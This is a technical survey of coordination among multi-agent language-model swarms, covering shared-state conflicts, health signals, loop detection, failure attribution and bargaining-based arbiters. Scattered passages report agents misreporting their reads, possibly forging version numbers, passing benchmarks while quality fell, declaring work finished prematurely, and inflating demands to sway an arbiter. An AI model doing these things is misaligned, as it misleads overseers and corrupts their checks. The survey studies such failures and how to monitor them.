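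CoAgent's guarantee of serializability depends on a notified agent correctly judging whether the change affects its plan, and then repairing exactly the right actions. In 5 of the 100 trials, the agent misjudged the notice it received. The trials used DeepSeek v4 flash, an inexpensive model, and a stronger one would probably do better. But small error rates add up in a large swarm. If a run contained ten independent judgements, each with a 5% chance of error, at least one would be wrong about 40% of the time, and the error would be silent, like the original conflict.

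The requirement to declare every read and write is also hard to meet, because agents tend to use a general command line, where nobody can tell in advance what a command will touch. CoAgent therefore includes another agent that builds suitable tools on request. Agents with these tools passed 63 of 71 cluster tasks, while agents with a command line passed 45. Lyu and colleagues attribute the gain to the list of tools, which served as a checklist of likely faults, so the result is not evidence about conflicts.

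### Reads that a monitor misses

A server can record what it delivers instead of relying on declarations. In *S-Bus*, Khan (2026) built a server that logs each shared item an agent fetches and its version. When the agent submits work, the server compares the log with the current versions. Suppose an agent fetches a database description, writes code for that database, and submits it after another agent has switched the project to a different database. The server rejects the code, and the agent fetches the new description and tries again.

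In 80 trials, four agents planned data systems together. With the check off, 590 of 639 submissions (92%) relied on something that had since changed, compared with none of 638 with the check on. The 92% rate comes from the test's design, in which all four agents kept changing items that the others depended on.

A server can log only what it delivers, but an agent can also use an item it retained from an earlier step. In Khan's logs of coding tasks, 73.9% of the references to shared items had no matching fetch in the same step. A log kept for the whole session covered 99.8% of the items that agents reported using.

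Those reports were unreliable. A human annotator judged that 49% of the claimed uses were not real, and a language model judge put the figure at 32%. The 99.8% is therefore weak evidence of how well the log covers what shaped an agent's work. A monitor that relies on the reports will reject good work over changes that made no difference when agents claim too much, and let outdated work through when they leave out something they used. Searching the agents' text for item names recovered only 7% of the claimed uses, while separate language models that read the text recovered between 59% and 77%.

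S-Bus also assumes that agents do not forge their read lists or version numbers. An agent that wants its change accepted has a reason to forge them, since it can then claim to have read the latest version. Khan plans to have agents sign their requests. A signature would stop one agent from posing as another, but an agent could still sign a false read list.

### How many coordination failures are conflicts?

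Yang and colleagues argue that many failures blamed on poor communication are really conflicts over shared state, and that designers should prioritize concurrency control. The canary case and the loss in deer-flow show that such failures happen even when each agent does its own job well. The evidence that they make up a large share of all failures is much weaker.

Two of the figures that Yang and colleagues cite come from *Silo-Bench*, a test by Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) in which each agent holds part of the data and the group must combine it. Agents submitted answers too early in 37.2% of the analysed runs and failed to agree in 29.9%. Yang and colleagues add these percentages and classify 67.1% of failures as concurrency failures. But the percentages are shares of all analysed runs, including successful ones, and 67 runs had both problems. At least one of the two problems occurred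 in 135 of about 301 runs, or 45%.

The bigger difficulty is that the fault was stopping too soon. One agent submitted its answer after hearing from only 28 of 100 agents. Nobody had changed its data in the meantime, and all agents acted in synchronised rounds. Making every agent wait for all the data might well have helped, as Yang and colleagues suggest. Liu and colleagues, three of whom also wrote the position paper, blame the agents' reasoning. In 28.6% of runs, agents received everything they needed and still calculated the wrong answer.

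A widely used classification by Cemri and colleagues puts 36.9% of failures under "inter-agent misalignment". According to *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026), this category includes restarted conversations, drifting off the task and ignoring other agents' input. *LumiMAS* (2025) adds withheld information and actions that do not match an agent's reasoning. A stale read could cause some of these failures, for example when a correction arrives too late and the agent seems to have ignored it. But the category describes symptoms, and nobody has counted how many come from conflicts. Khan believes that conflicts are largely missing from such classifications because current tests seldom make agents compete for shared state. Conflicts could therefore be more common in working swarms than in benchmarks.

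Yang and colleagues limit their claim to agents that share changing state while they reason. Even among such agents, preventing conflicts doesn't make their contributions consistent. In one of Khan's experiments, several agents wrote to a single shared item. With S-Bus's check on, every contribution survived, including those that disagreed, and every result contradicted itself. When later writes replaced earlier ones, 85.6% of results contradicted themselves.

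Some conflicts in meaning do not appear in a record of reads and writes. Suppose one agent writes a timer that expects seconds, and another writes a program that will send it milliseconds. They edit different files and never read each other's work, so the precedence graph has no arrow between them. Serializability does not prevent this mistake, because it guarantees only a result that the agents could have produced by working one at a time, and they could have made the same mistake that way.

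Conflicts between agents' goals can look even more orderly. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) describes failures that arise only when agents have separate principals, including acts that are faithful to one principal but a failure for another. Suppose one agent has orders to cut costs and another to keep a website fast. The first reads the current number of servers and lowers it. The second reads the new number and raises it again, and they continue like this all night. Every read is up to date and no update gets lost. The log records each change but not how many servers there should be.

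## Measuring whether a swarm is working together

The two agents that raise and lower the number of servers all night would pass most of the checks described so far. Their fault appears only when someone compares their activity with what it achieved. Coordination health is how much of a swarm's joint activity turns into progress, judged from signals that software can log. Judging it takes several signals, because agents can lose time waiting, redo their own work, repeat each other's, or stay busy with things that don't matter.

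### Seven signals

The share of time that agents spend waiting is easy to log. It rises when agents queue for a lock, when they deadlock, or when a peer crashes. In a swarm of 200, a starving agent that waits forever adds only half a percentage point to the average, so a monitor should also record the longest current wait. A low average doesn't prove that agents are working together. Carlini's sixteen compiler agents were all busy while they fixed the same bug and overwrote one another's fixes.

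The number of tasks finished per agent-hour would have exposed that problem, since it falls whenever agents get in each other's way. But it also falls when tasks are harder, and it rises when agents pick easy ones. Somebody also has to define "finished", usually with a test, and an agent can learn to pass the test without doing the job well. *Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems* (Aiersilan and Savitt, 2026) mentions an agent that optimised itself to cut costs and still passed every benchmark while the quality of its output fell.

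The abort and redo rate is the share of attempts that agents abandon or repeat. It measures how often agents collide, but only if something checks for collisions. In the canary case, the uncoordinated agents redid nothing and left a faulty cluster, while the agents using CoAgent redid one step and got it right. A high rate can also come from an overly strict check, such as one that rejects work after any change to a version number.

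Duplicated work is harder to count, because two agents can do the same job in different files. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a study from Google and MIT, measured redundancy when comparing teams of agents with single agents. The paper defines redundancy in one place as the average similarity in meaning between the agents' outputs, and in another as the fraction of subtasks that more than one agent performed. These measures can differ a lot, since two reports on different companies may read alike, and two agents may attempt the same subtask and reach opposite answers. Duplication can also be useful, because a second attempt may reveal an error in the first.

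A rising number of messages per finished task suggests that agents are spending their effort on talking. In Kim and colleagues' tests, teams used 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens as a single agent. But too few messages can be just as bad. In *DPBench*, one round of messages per move was too few to help Gemini's philosophers, but three rounds were enough.

The spread of work shows whether a few agents are doing most of it. If 200 agents finish 400 tasks, each may have finished two, or twenty agents may have finished twenty each while the rest did nothing. The second pattern can be a sign of starvation, or of a planner that keeps choosing the same agents. But an equal spread isn't always best. The odd–even rule gave the philosophers the most meals but divided them least equally, and an agent whose job is to plan will finish no coding tasks.

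The last signal is how often agents do what they said they would do. Teammates plan around these announcements, so a low rate means that many agents are acting on false information. But agents can do everything they announced and still deadlock, as when all five dining philosophers say they will take the left fork and then take it. The rate also falls when an agent drops its plan because a teammate has already done the job, even though this saves work.

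Kim and colleagues tested how well signals of this kind predict success. Their statistical model used overhead, message density, redundancy, efficiency (success divided by relative cost) and a measure of how errors spread. It explained 37% of the variation in success on combinations of language model, task and team that were not used to fit it. A simpler model, which used only the capability of the language model, the number of tools and the number of agents, explained 36%. None of the five coordination measures had a clear effect by itself, although efficiency mattered in combination with the number of tools. A fixed limit, such as ten messages per task, is therefore unlikely to suit every kind of work, and it makes more sense to compare a swarm with its own record on similar tasks.

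Aiersilan and Savitt show one way to combine signals into a single score. For each interaction between two agents, they calculate

*v* = 0.4 × progress + 0.2 × rework + 0.2 × checks + 0.2 × engagement,

where each part runs from about −1 to 1. The rework part is 2 × 0.3ⁿ − 1 after *n* repeats, so it is 1 if the agents got the job right the first time and −0.4 after one repeat. The checks part falls with each rejection or misuse of a tool, and engagement measures whether the other agent became more or less involved. The score then becomes a probability that the interaction was beneficial, *p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−2*v*)). If the agents complete a task after one repeat, with no rejections and no change in engagement, *v* is 0.52 and *p* is 0.74.

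This score retains more information than a pass or fail. But even a flawless interaction, with *v* = 1, gets a *p* of only 0.88. The remaining 12% comes from the shape of the formula, not from data on how often such interactions cause harm. Aiersilan and Savitt chose the weights by judgement, so the score is better for ranking interactions than for estimating risk.

### What happened at Cursor

Cursor met several of these problems when it used coding agents to build a web browser, as Lin describes in *Towards self-driving codebases*. It first tried a single agent, which lost track of the work and often reported success far too early. Cursor then mapped the dependencies between parts of the browser and manually started agents on the parts that could be built in parallel. This increased output, but the agents couldn't communicate, and the results were not much better.

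The first real swarm gave every agent equal status. The agents used a shared file to see what the others were doing and to claim tasks. They had to lock the file before changing it, but they held the lock too long or forgot to release it. According to Lin's earlier account, some crashed while holding the lock and some changed the file without locking it. More detailed instructions didn't help. Even when the lock worked, twenty agents slowed to the output of one to three agents and spent most of their time waiting.

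A short calculation shows why adding agents could not help. Suppose a task takes time *w*, not counting waits, and the agent holds the lock for time *h* of it. One agent working alone finishes 1/*w* tasks per unit of time. Only one agent can hold the lock at once, so the whole swarm can finish at most 1/*h*. Dividing the second rate by the first gives the limit:

output of the swarm ≤ *w*/*h* agents' worth.

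If a ten-minute task needs the lock for five minutes, a swarm of any size can produce no more than two agents that never wait. With twenty agents, each spends at least 90% of its time in the queue. If lock waits alone caused Cursor's slowdown, each agent held the lock for between a third and all of its working time. For 200 agents to stay busy on ten-minute tasks, each could hold the lock for at most three seconds per task. The real limit is a little lower, because agents sometimes arrive together and sometimes leave the lock idle.

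Cursor next tried optimistic control. This reduced the overhead, but the agents remained confused about who should do what. They also avoided hard tasks and made small, safe changes, so no agent took responsibility for the most important parts of the browser. A monitor that counted finished tasks could still have reported good progress.

Assigning roles worked better. A planner wrote the plan, an executor took charge of it and handed tasks to workers, and a judge decided after each round whether to run another. Each round lasted until its slowest worker finished, and the plan couldn't change before then. Cursor therefore merged the planner into the executor, which could now hand out tasks at any time. But the executor began to sleep at random, write code itself, start too few workers and declare the project finished too early. Lin blames its many jobs, which included planning, reviewing,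 merging and checking on workers.

In the final design, a planner does no coding. It hands tasks to workers and can pass part of the project to a subplanner, which can do the same. Each worker has its own copy of the code, never talks to other workers, and sends a report to the planner that assigned the task when it finishes. The report covers problems and doubts as well as results, so the planner can revise its plan.

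Cursor also removed the integrator, an agent that checked and merged everyone's changes. An integrator has the same limit as a lock, with *h* as the time it spends on each change. The final system peaked at about 1,000 commits (saved sets of changes) an hour, which would have left a single integrator 3.6 seconds for each. Workers could resolve merge conflicts themselves.

Without this check, Cursor accepted a small, steady rate of errors. It had tried requiring every commit to be free of errors, but then a single typo could halt the swarm while many agents tried to fix it at once. It suggests having an agent clean up a separate copy before release. Disk speed still limited the swarm, because several hundred agents were compiling the browser on one machine. In a later run, agents split the code into many self-contained packages, which cut compile time and raised output several times over.

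Lin's account is unusually frank about failures, but it is not a controlled experiment. Cursor changed models as well as designs, moving from Claude Opus 4.5 to GPT-5.1 and then GPT-5.2, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the planners. The number of commits is also a poor measure of how useful each one was.

### What more agents add

When no lock or integrator limits a swarm, its output can keep growing, though more slowly than its size. Ord's estimate of the "stepping on toes" parameter λ implies that doubling the number of agents raises output by 41 to 62%. At λ = 0.6, the middle of Ord's range, output per agent falls by 60% when a swarm grows from 10 agents to 100, even if nothing has gone wrong. But doubling a swarm that is already at its lock limit adds no output. Running a larger swarm for an hour can therefore help an engineer tell ordinary diminishing returns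 from a bottleneck.

Much of the gain from adding agents is speed. Understanding AI reports that in Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5.5, 100 agents were far ahead of 10 or 30 after two hours, but the smaller groups caught up when they had longer. Brown credits the model with most of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result and the use of many agents with less than a tenth. But researchers at Microsoft and the University of California, Berkeley, found that teams beat single agents on some benchmarks even when the single agents had ample time. On one task, only a team finished. Teams helped most on long tasks where agents could check their progress.

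On other tasks, a team does worse than one agent. Kim and colleagues compared single agents with four kinds of team on six benchmarks, using nine models and 260 combinations in all. In an independent team, agents worked alone and software combined their answers. A centralized team had a lead agent, a decentralized team debated as equals, and a hybrid team had a lead agent and some direct contact between members. Every arrangement had the same total computing budget. The table gives the single agents' average success rate and the relative change with the best and worst kinds of team.

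| Task | One agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% (centralized) | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9.2% (decentralized) | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% (decentralized) | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% (independent) | −19.2% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52.2% | −2.1% (hybrid) | −14.9% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% (hybrid) | −70.0% |

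The average effect of using a team was almost exactly zero. Financial analysis divides well, because one agent can read company filings while another follows regulatory news and a third combines what they find. But crafting an object in Minecraft is a short chain of steps. A single agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials and crafted the object, while a team assigned separate agents to look up the recipe and check an inventory that everyone could already see. Each message about these needless subtasks left less of a fixed budget for reasoning.

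Kim and colleagues also conclude that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. The table fits this only loosely, since office tasks are above that threshold and still gained a little, while two of the three tasks below it gained very little. Their statistical model correctly predicted the best arrangement for 87% of combinations not used to fit it, which is more useful than its modest ability to predict exact scores. However, the agents ran on GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and older or smaller models, and teams had at most four agents, so the study is better evidence about which tasks to divide than about how large a swarm should be.

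Group size matters more when agents have to agree. In *Flag Game* (2026), Pavlova and Tanaka gave each agent a small piece of a hidden national flag and asked which country it belonged to. Agents then exchanged guesses in pairs. With copies of GPT-4o, average accuracy was highest at 16 agents and fell in larger groups. In one example, a group of four lacked decisive evidence, a group of 16 agreed correctly on France, and a group of 64 split between France and Peru, whose flags both have white and red vertical stripes.

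Small groups often failed by reaching a consensus (defined in the study as at least 85% agreement) on the wrong country, while large groups more often split into two camps. Each agent takes part in about the same number of exchanges regardless of group size and remembers at most eight messages, so in a larger group it hears from a smaller share of the members.

These results depend on how the agents communicate. GPT-5.4 did better than GPT-4o when every agent could see all the others' current guesses, but worse when agents communicated in pairs. With public guesses, instructions about how to use others' evidence raised the average share of correct answers from 54% to 81%. In pairs, encouraging agents to rely on others helped only up to a point, after which errors spread. The best size of 16 therefore applies to one old model exchanging messages in pairs and should not be used as a general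 limit.

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, tested agreement when neither option was better. Agents started with random opinions, A or B. One agent at a time saw the list of everyone else's opinions and chose again, until each had done so about ten times. For most models, the probability of choosing A was close to

*P* = ½ [tanh(β*m*) + 1],

where *m* is the share of agents favouring A minus the share favouring B, and β, the majority force, measures how strongly agents follow the majority. Suppose 60% favour A, so *m* is 0.2. At β = 1, an agent chooses A with a probability of about 60%, so the majority doesn't grow. At β = 3.75, the value that fits GPT-4 Turbo, the probability is 82% and the majority quickly takes over. At β = 0, every choice is a coin toss.

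Full agreement also requires β to exceed roughly half the natural logarithm of the group's size, which is 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. Since β tends to fall as groups grow, most models have a maximum group size, beyond which agreement would take impractically long. De Marzo and colleagues put it at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still well above the threshold at 1,000, the largest group they tested. These models are now old, and the more capable ones generally managed larger groups, so the limit may not affect current models in swarms of a few hundred agents.

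GPT-4o could thus agree in groups of 80 but was most accurate in groups of 16. The tasks reward different behaviour. An agent can safely follow the majority when either answer will do, such as when a swarm is choosing a naming convention. But when there is one correct answer, such as the cause of a fault, the majority may be wrong, and the few agents with good evidence have to persuade the rest.

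Group size also matters when each agent can gain at the group's expense. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) simulated users who could choose agents with selfish or collective instructions and switch to whichever did better. In groups of 64, selfish instructions came to dominate in every game, and the groups did badly. In groups of four, collective instructions held up well in two games, one about contributing to a common fund and one about sharing a limited resource. A small group is more likely to consist entirely of cooperative agents, and such groups can do well enough for others to copy them. An overall measure of output would show the decline in the larger groups, but not that the agents' goals caused it.

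### Catching loops and stalls

Signals about a whole swarm don't show which agent is stuck. An agent can also get stuck on its own. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) cites a study by Bouzenia and colleagues that found repeated actions were one of the recurring faults in 120 runs of single agents.

The simplest safeguard is a step limit. LangGraph, a widely used toolkit for building agents, stops a run after 25 steps by default, according to *The Cognitive Companion* (Khan and Khan, 2026). A limit is certain to end any loop it covers, but it also ends long jobs that are going well, and jobs can be very long (Cursor's swarm ran for a week). Developers may also put the limit in the wrong place. For example, they may limit a conversation between two agents to ten turns but let a third agent restart it whenever the result is unsatisfactory, so the conversations can continue forever.

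Rules about repeated patterns are more selective. OpenHands, a coding agent, has a module that checks an agent's recent actions for five such patterns. A typical rule might flag an agent that runs the same command four times and gets the same error each time. Such rules miss loops in which the agent keeps changing its wording, and they can wrongly flag an agent that is checking every minute whether a build has finished. They also work poorly when a loop involves two agents but the log covers only one. In the server example, the loop is easier to detect by watching the number of servers, which keeps returning to the same two values.

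A language model can look for less obvious repetition. Khan and Khan had a model read an agent's last three steps after every second step and decide whether the agent was on track, looping, drifting or stuck. If necessary, the model added a hint to the agent's instructions. This reduced repetition by 52 to 62% on tasks prone to loops and increased computing by about 11%, equivalent to adding 22 agents to a swarm of 200. On more structured tasks, the hints had no effect or made results worse. These figures are preliminary because the main test used one small model, six tasks and three runs per condition.

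Engineers can find some loops before running the code. In *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026), Hou, Wang and colleagues searched the code of 6,549 agent projects for loops that weren't guaranteed to stop. Their tool turns each program into a graph of model calls, tool calls and handovers between agents, looks for groups of steps that can lead back to one another, and checks whether a limit covers the whole path. An exit that depends on the model's own output doesn't count as a limit, because the model may never produce the output that triggers it.

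The tool reported 74 cases, and a manual review confirmed 68 of them, in 47 projects. Fourteen were conversations between agents with no limit on turns. In another case, a planner kept asking a model for a plan until the answer was in the right format, and ignored the errors when it wasn't. If the model never succeeded, the program would keep retrying, and each attempt would cost money. The reviewers confirmed that nothing in the code would stop these loops, not that any had run forever. The search also excludes loops that can be recognized only from the content of the agents' work, so it wouldn't find two agents that keep reversing each other's edits through separate tasks that each have a proper limit.

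### When alarms outnumber faults

A detector that seems accurate for one agent can raise too many false alarms in a swarm. Suppose a monitor checks 200 agents every minute and wrongly reports a healthy agent as stuck in 0.1% of checks. It makes 200 × 60 = 12,000 checks an hour, so it raises 12 false alarms. If one agent does get stuck in that hour and the monitor catches it, only one of the 13 alarms is real. If each false alarm takes five minutes to investigate, the 12 of them take one person the full hour.

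If errors were independent, requiring two alarms in a row from the same agent would cut the false alarm rate to one in a million, or about one false alarm every three and a half days. But an agent waiting for a slow model call will probably still look stuck a minute later, so the second check should search the wait-for graph, as with timeouts.

How sensitive a monitor should be also depends on what happens after an alarm. Aiersilan and Savitt simulated circuit breakers, rules that suspend an agent when its recent interactions look too harmful. Overly strict thresholds greatly reduced the value the agents produced. In one comparison, a set of strict rules cut it by more than 40% without making the accepted interactions any safer. The main simulations used five to ten scripted agents, so the percentages wouldn't carry over to a real swarm, but any monitor that suspends healthy agents will reduce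 the value the swarm produces.

Agents that stop too early are harder to catch than those that loop. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) studied customer-service agents that left tasks unfinished but ended with a fluent, polite reply. Its detector compared the internal activity of the agent's neural network with its activity in successful runs. Given a randomly chosen failed run and a randomly chosen successful one, the detector scored the failed run higher 79% of the time, compared with 72% for counting steps. A language model asked to judge the transcripts labeled 99% of runs as failures and ranked them no better than chance.

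The detector's figure fell to 62% on failures with no tool errors, which are the hardest to notice. It also needs access to the model's internals, which a firm renting a closed model doesn't have. Naagarajan and Streif set the alarm threshold to flag 10% of good runs. If 200 agents each completed one good run an hour, that would add 20 false alarms an hour. They therefore recommend using the detector to decide which runs people should review first.

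### Finding the cause after a failure

After a team fails, developers want to know which agent was responsible and at which step. Researchers call this failure attribution. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines the decisive step as the earliest point at which failure became inevitable. If one agent invents a fact and the agent assigned to check it misses the error, the checker is responsible by this definition, because the team could still have recovered until the check.

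Chen and colleagues collected 220 failed runs from three agent systems and had experts label them. They then tested several ways for a language model to find the cause of a failure, including reading the entire log at once, going through it step by step, and repeatedly deciding which half contained the mistake. The best method that used only the log let an agent browse it and look up details. An extended version also reran the system from a suspected step to see what would have happened otherwise.

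| Evidence available | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Full log and the correct answer to the task | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| The same, plus reruns | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| Full log without the correct answer | 59.1% | 26.1% |
| Agents' outputs only, and the correct answer | 54% | 17% |

Saving the instructions and messages that each agent received therefore helps more than choosing a cleverer method. Experts don't always agree on the step either. Before discussing their differences, they scored 0.64 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, so even an ideal method wouldn't always match such labels.

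Naming the right agent may also be easier than it seems, because a model can do so by blaming the agent that did most of the work. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports that, on one set of runs, GPT-4o named the right agent in 60% of cases but the right step in only 7%. The task is harder when several agents may be at fault. Xu and Gao's *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) examines a test in which GPT-4.1 identified exactly the right set of faulty agents in 20.7% of conversations.

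Some higher scores come from clues that wouldn't exist in a real failure. *Who&When Pro* contains 12,326 failed runs, each made by replaying a successful run up to some point and then introducing an error. In one part, where an agent plays a text game, Xu and Gao found that GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 located the error in 56 to 59% of runs. But in nearly every run, the agent's written reasoning stopped right after the error, a side effect of how the error was introduced. A rule that ignored the content of the reasoning and picked the last step that had any was right 99.7% of the time.

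Models trained on these labels learned the same shortcut. They scored at least 99.7%, then lost 31 to 99 percentage points when Xu and Gao added reasoning to the later steps. The untrained models lost at most 9 points. This is a reason to be cautious about specialised tools such as *AgenTracer*, a small model whose training data included deliberately introduced faults. However, *AgenTracer* beat Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 by up to 18% on a separate collection of failures, so a clue in its training data can't easily explain the whole improvement.

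Naagarajan and Streif question whether most failures have a decisive step. For each failed customer-service run, they tested whether the correct actions could still have completed the task after each change the agent made. Only 66 of 596 failures had a change that made success impossible. In the others, the agent stopped while the task was still achievable, and the step labeled decisive was the point where it gave up, usually the last step. On their collections of runs, always naming the last step was right 67 to 96% of the time. A tool for finding causes should at least beat that rule, but the tools they tested did not do so on failures where the agent gave up.

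These studies cover single agents and small teams. The runs on which GPT-4o scored 60% and 7% involved fewer than six agents on average, and a swarm of 200 agents produces a much longer log, with many simultaneous events. At present, automated attribution can suggest where to look, but a developer who changed an agent solely because a model identified one step as the cause of a failure would usually change the wrong thing.

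*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) objects to giving each failure a single correct label, and collects experts' differing explanations and their reasons. This approach is especially important for coordination failures. In the canary case, the fault lay in the order of the two agents' steps, so blaming either step would miss it. In the server case, no reordering would help, and the changes will continue until somebody decides how many servers to run.

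## Arbiters and bargaining solutions

When one agent keeps raising the number of servers and another keeps lowering it, they need a decision that binds them both. An arbiter can make one, such as fixing the number at twelve until Monday. A mediator can only propose twelve, and either agent may refuse and carry on as before.

A mediator doesn't need the power to enforce a proposal if neither agent would gain by abandoning it alone. Shedlezki and Agmon (2026), in *Intermittent Strategic Cooperation of Two Selfish Agents on Graphs*, study two agents on separate journeys that can pass certain points, such as gates, faster together. In one of their examples, an agent that waits for the other leaves the first such point at time 8 instead of 7, but reaches its goal at 18 instead of 19. They proved that there is always at least one pair of routes from which neither agent would gain by deviating alone.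 When there are several such pairs, they use bargaining solutions to choose one.

The server agents have no such arrangement, so somebody has to impose one. But the prospect of an imposed decision affects how agents negotiate beforehand. Suppose the cost agent wants 8 servers, the speed agent wants 16, and everyone knows that the arbiter will split the difference. An honest request would get the speed agent 12, so it does better to demand 24, which gets it the 16 it wants. Powers (2015), in *An Analysis of Dual-Issue Final-Offer Arbitration*, calls this the chilling effect and adds that the best arbitration scheme is the one people use least often.

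### What the dispute turns on

Some disputes are about facts. Suppose one agent wants to reverse a library upgrade, claiming that it broke the build, and another says the upgrade is harmless. The arbiter should run the tests with and without the upgrade, since a compromise between the two claims would be pointless.

Others are mostly coordination problems. In the earlier game of morning and evening slots, almost any fixed rule works, such as giving the morning to the lower-numbered agent, because even the agent that gets the evening does better than it would in a crash.

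In the dispute over the last test run before tonight's release, the payments team and the search team may agree on every fact and still want different outcomes because their interests conflict. The arbiter therefore needs a principle for dividing what is available.

Many disputes involve both facts, such as how quickly the website responds with 8 servers, and interests, such as how much the principal would pay for a faster page. It makes sense to check the facts first, because if the site is just as fast with 8 servers as with 16, there is nothing left to bargain over.

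### Priority rules

The simplest arbiters are priority rules, such as serving the earliest request, the most urgent job or the lowest-numbered agent first. Serving requests in order of arrival is not always neutral, because arrival order often depends on network delays unrelated to the agents' needs.

In *Auditing Action Settlement in LLM Agent Environments*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026) measured how much the order of processing agents' requests affects the outcome. In each of eight situations, they fixed the requests of six simulated agents on a grid and processed them in all 720 possible orders. When software carried out the requests one by one, a contest for the same cell had four different results. A line of agents moving forward had six, because an agent could not step into the next cell until the agent ahead had left it. Each of four other rules, applied to all the requests together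 before any agent moved, gave the same result in every order.

A rule that is independent of order is not necessarily useful. One of the four rules rejected every agent that wanted a contested cell. The table shows the results of longer runs, of 24 steps each, in which six agents had to get through a doorway. The last column counts agents that failed to move at least eight times in a row.

| Rule | Agents at their goal at the end | Agents with a long wait |
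|---|---|---|
| Reject all contenders | 31.25% | 68.75% |
| One by one, in order of arrival | 89.58% | 4.17% |
| Lowest number first | 91.67% | 7.64% |
| Random tickets | 90.28% | 6.94% |
| Rotating priority | 88.89% | 8.33% |

When four agents each had to visit a shared central cell and return home, none finished under the rejecting rule and all finished under the other four. At the doorway, those four rules performed too similarly for 24 runs to rank them. They do differ in which agents they disadvantage, since "lowest number first" favours the same agents every time.

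None of the rules was optimal either. Across 120 random situations with a maximum of 495 possible moves in total, random tickets allowed 488 and one-by-one processing allowed 451.

The agents in these tests followed scripts. Chen and colleagues also replayed 5,379 decisions from earlier runs with language models, but no two agents in those runs had made valid attempts to enter the same cell, so all five rules gave identical results. The effect of the choice of rule on language-model agents therefore remains untested.

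### Language models as arbiters

Unlike a priority rule, a language model acting as arbiter can read the agents' arguments. *AGENTREL04-BP01 Implement the arbiter agent pattern for coordinated multi-agent systems*, guidance from Amazon Web Services, recommends a separate arbiter agent that acts only when another agent asks it to settle a conflict. Routing every interaction through the arbiter would create a bottleneck, like the integrator that Cursor removed. The guidance suggests priority rules for contested resources, confidence scores for conflicting decisions, and instructions to undo actions that break a constraint. It also advises developers to store these policies outside the arbiter's code so that they can correct them quickly, and to pass any conflict that the arbiter can't resolve to a person.

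AWS gives no measurements of how well this works. Confidence scores can help with disputes about facts if the agents' confidence tracks how often they are right. They don't help with disputes about interests, because the payments agent and the search agent may each be entirely certain that its team wants the test run.

A language model that settles such a dispute by general judgment also applies some principle of division, but nobody can tell which one, or whether it will apply the same one next time. It is safer to have the model establish the facts and record how much each agent stands to gain, and then to calculate the division with one of the several published formulas that economists have developed.

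### Nash's solution

Suppose two agents, A and B, have to split 10 hours on a machine. A gains 1 unit of utility per hour. B gains 2 per hour but can use only 6 hours. If they don't agree, both get 0, and this pair of payoffs, (0, 0), is called the disagreement point.

A bargaining solution is a rule that picks one outcome from those available, given the agents' utilities and the disagreement point. The mathematician John Nash proposed the best-known one. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, meant it as an account of what two fully rational bargainers with equal skill would expect to get. An arbiter can also use it as a rule for what to award. It rests on four axioms:

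- **Efficiency:** no other available outcome is better for both agents.
- **Symmetry:** if the situation looks the same from both sides, the agents get the same.
- **Scale invariance:** changing the units or the zero point of an agent's utilities does not change the outcome.
- **Contraction independence:** if some options disappear but the chosen one is still available, it remains the choice. Economists often call this axiom "independence of irrelevant alternatives".

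Nash proved that only one rule satisfies all four. It picks the outcome, acceptable to both, that maximises the product of the agents' gains over the disagreement point:

(*u*_A − *d*_A) × (*u*_B − *d*_B),

where *u* is an agent's utility from the outcome and *d* is its utility without a deal. If A gets *x* hours, the product is *x* × 2(10 − *x*), which is largest at *x* = 5. A gains 5, B gains 10, and the product is 50. Giving B all 6 hours it can use would produce 4 × 12 = 48.

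The machine example shows why the axioms force this answer. Dividing A's utilities by 5 and B's by 10, which scale invariance allows, makes the five-hour split worth 1 to each agent. Every way of using all ten hours then gives the agents a total of 2. If B could use all ten hours, the options would form a symmetrical triangle containing every pair of gains that adds up to 2 or less. Symmetry requires equal gains and efficiency requires a total of 2, so each agent would get 1. B's actual limit of 6 hours removes some options but not the five-hour split, so by contraction independence the answer stays the same.

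The general proof follows the same steps. After rescaling, the outcome with the largest product is worth 1 to each agent, but Nash also had to show that no other outcome has a total above 2. If one did, the agents could toss a weighted coin between the two outcomes, and with the right weights the coin toss would have a product above 1, which contradicts the choice of the largest product. The proof therefore assumes that agents accept lotteries and value them at their average utility.

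### Three other rules

Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, surveys the main alternatives. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives each agent the same fraction of its maximum possible gain. A could gain at most 10 and B at most 12, so the rule gives A 6.25 hours, at which each agent gains 62.5% of its maximum. The egalitarian rule gives both agents the same gain. The utilitarian rule maximises the total gain, so B gets every hour it can use.

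| Rule | A's hours | B's hours | A's gain | B's gain | Keeps | Drops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | Scale invariance, contraction independence | Monotonicity |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 6.25 | 3.75 | 6.25 | 7.5 | Scale invariance, individual monotonicity | Contraction independence |
| Egalitarian | 6.67 | 3.33 | 6.67 | 6.67 | Contraction independence, strong monotonicity | Scale invariance |
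| Utilitarian | 4 | 6 | 4 | 12 | Contraction independence | Scale invariance, monotonicity |

Monotonicity means that new options should not hurt an agent. The strong version applies to any new options, while the individual version applies only if they do not raise the most that the other agent could get.

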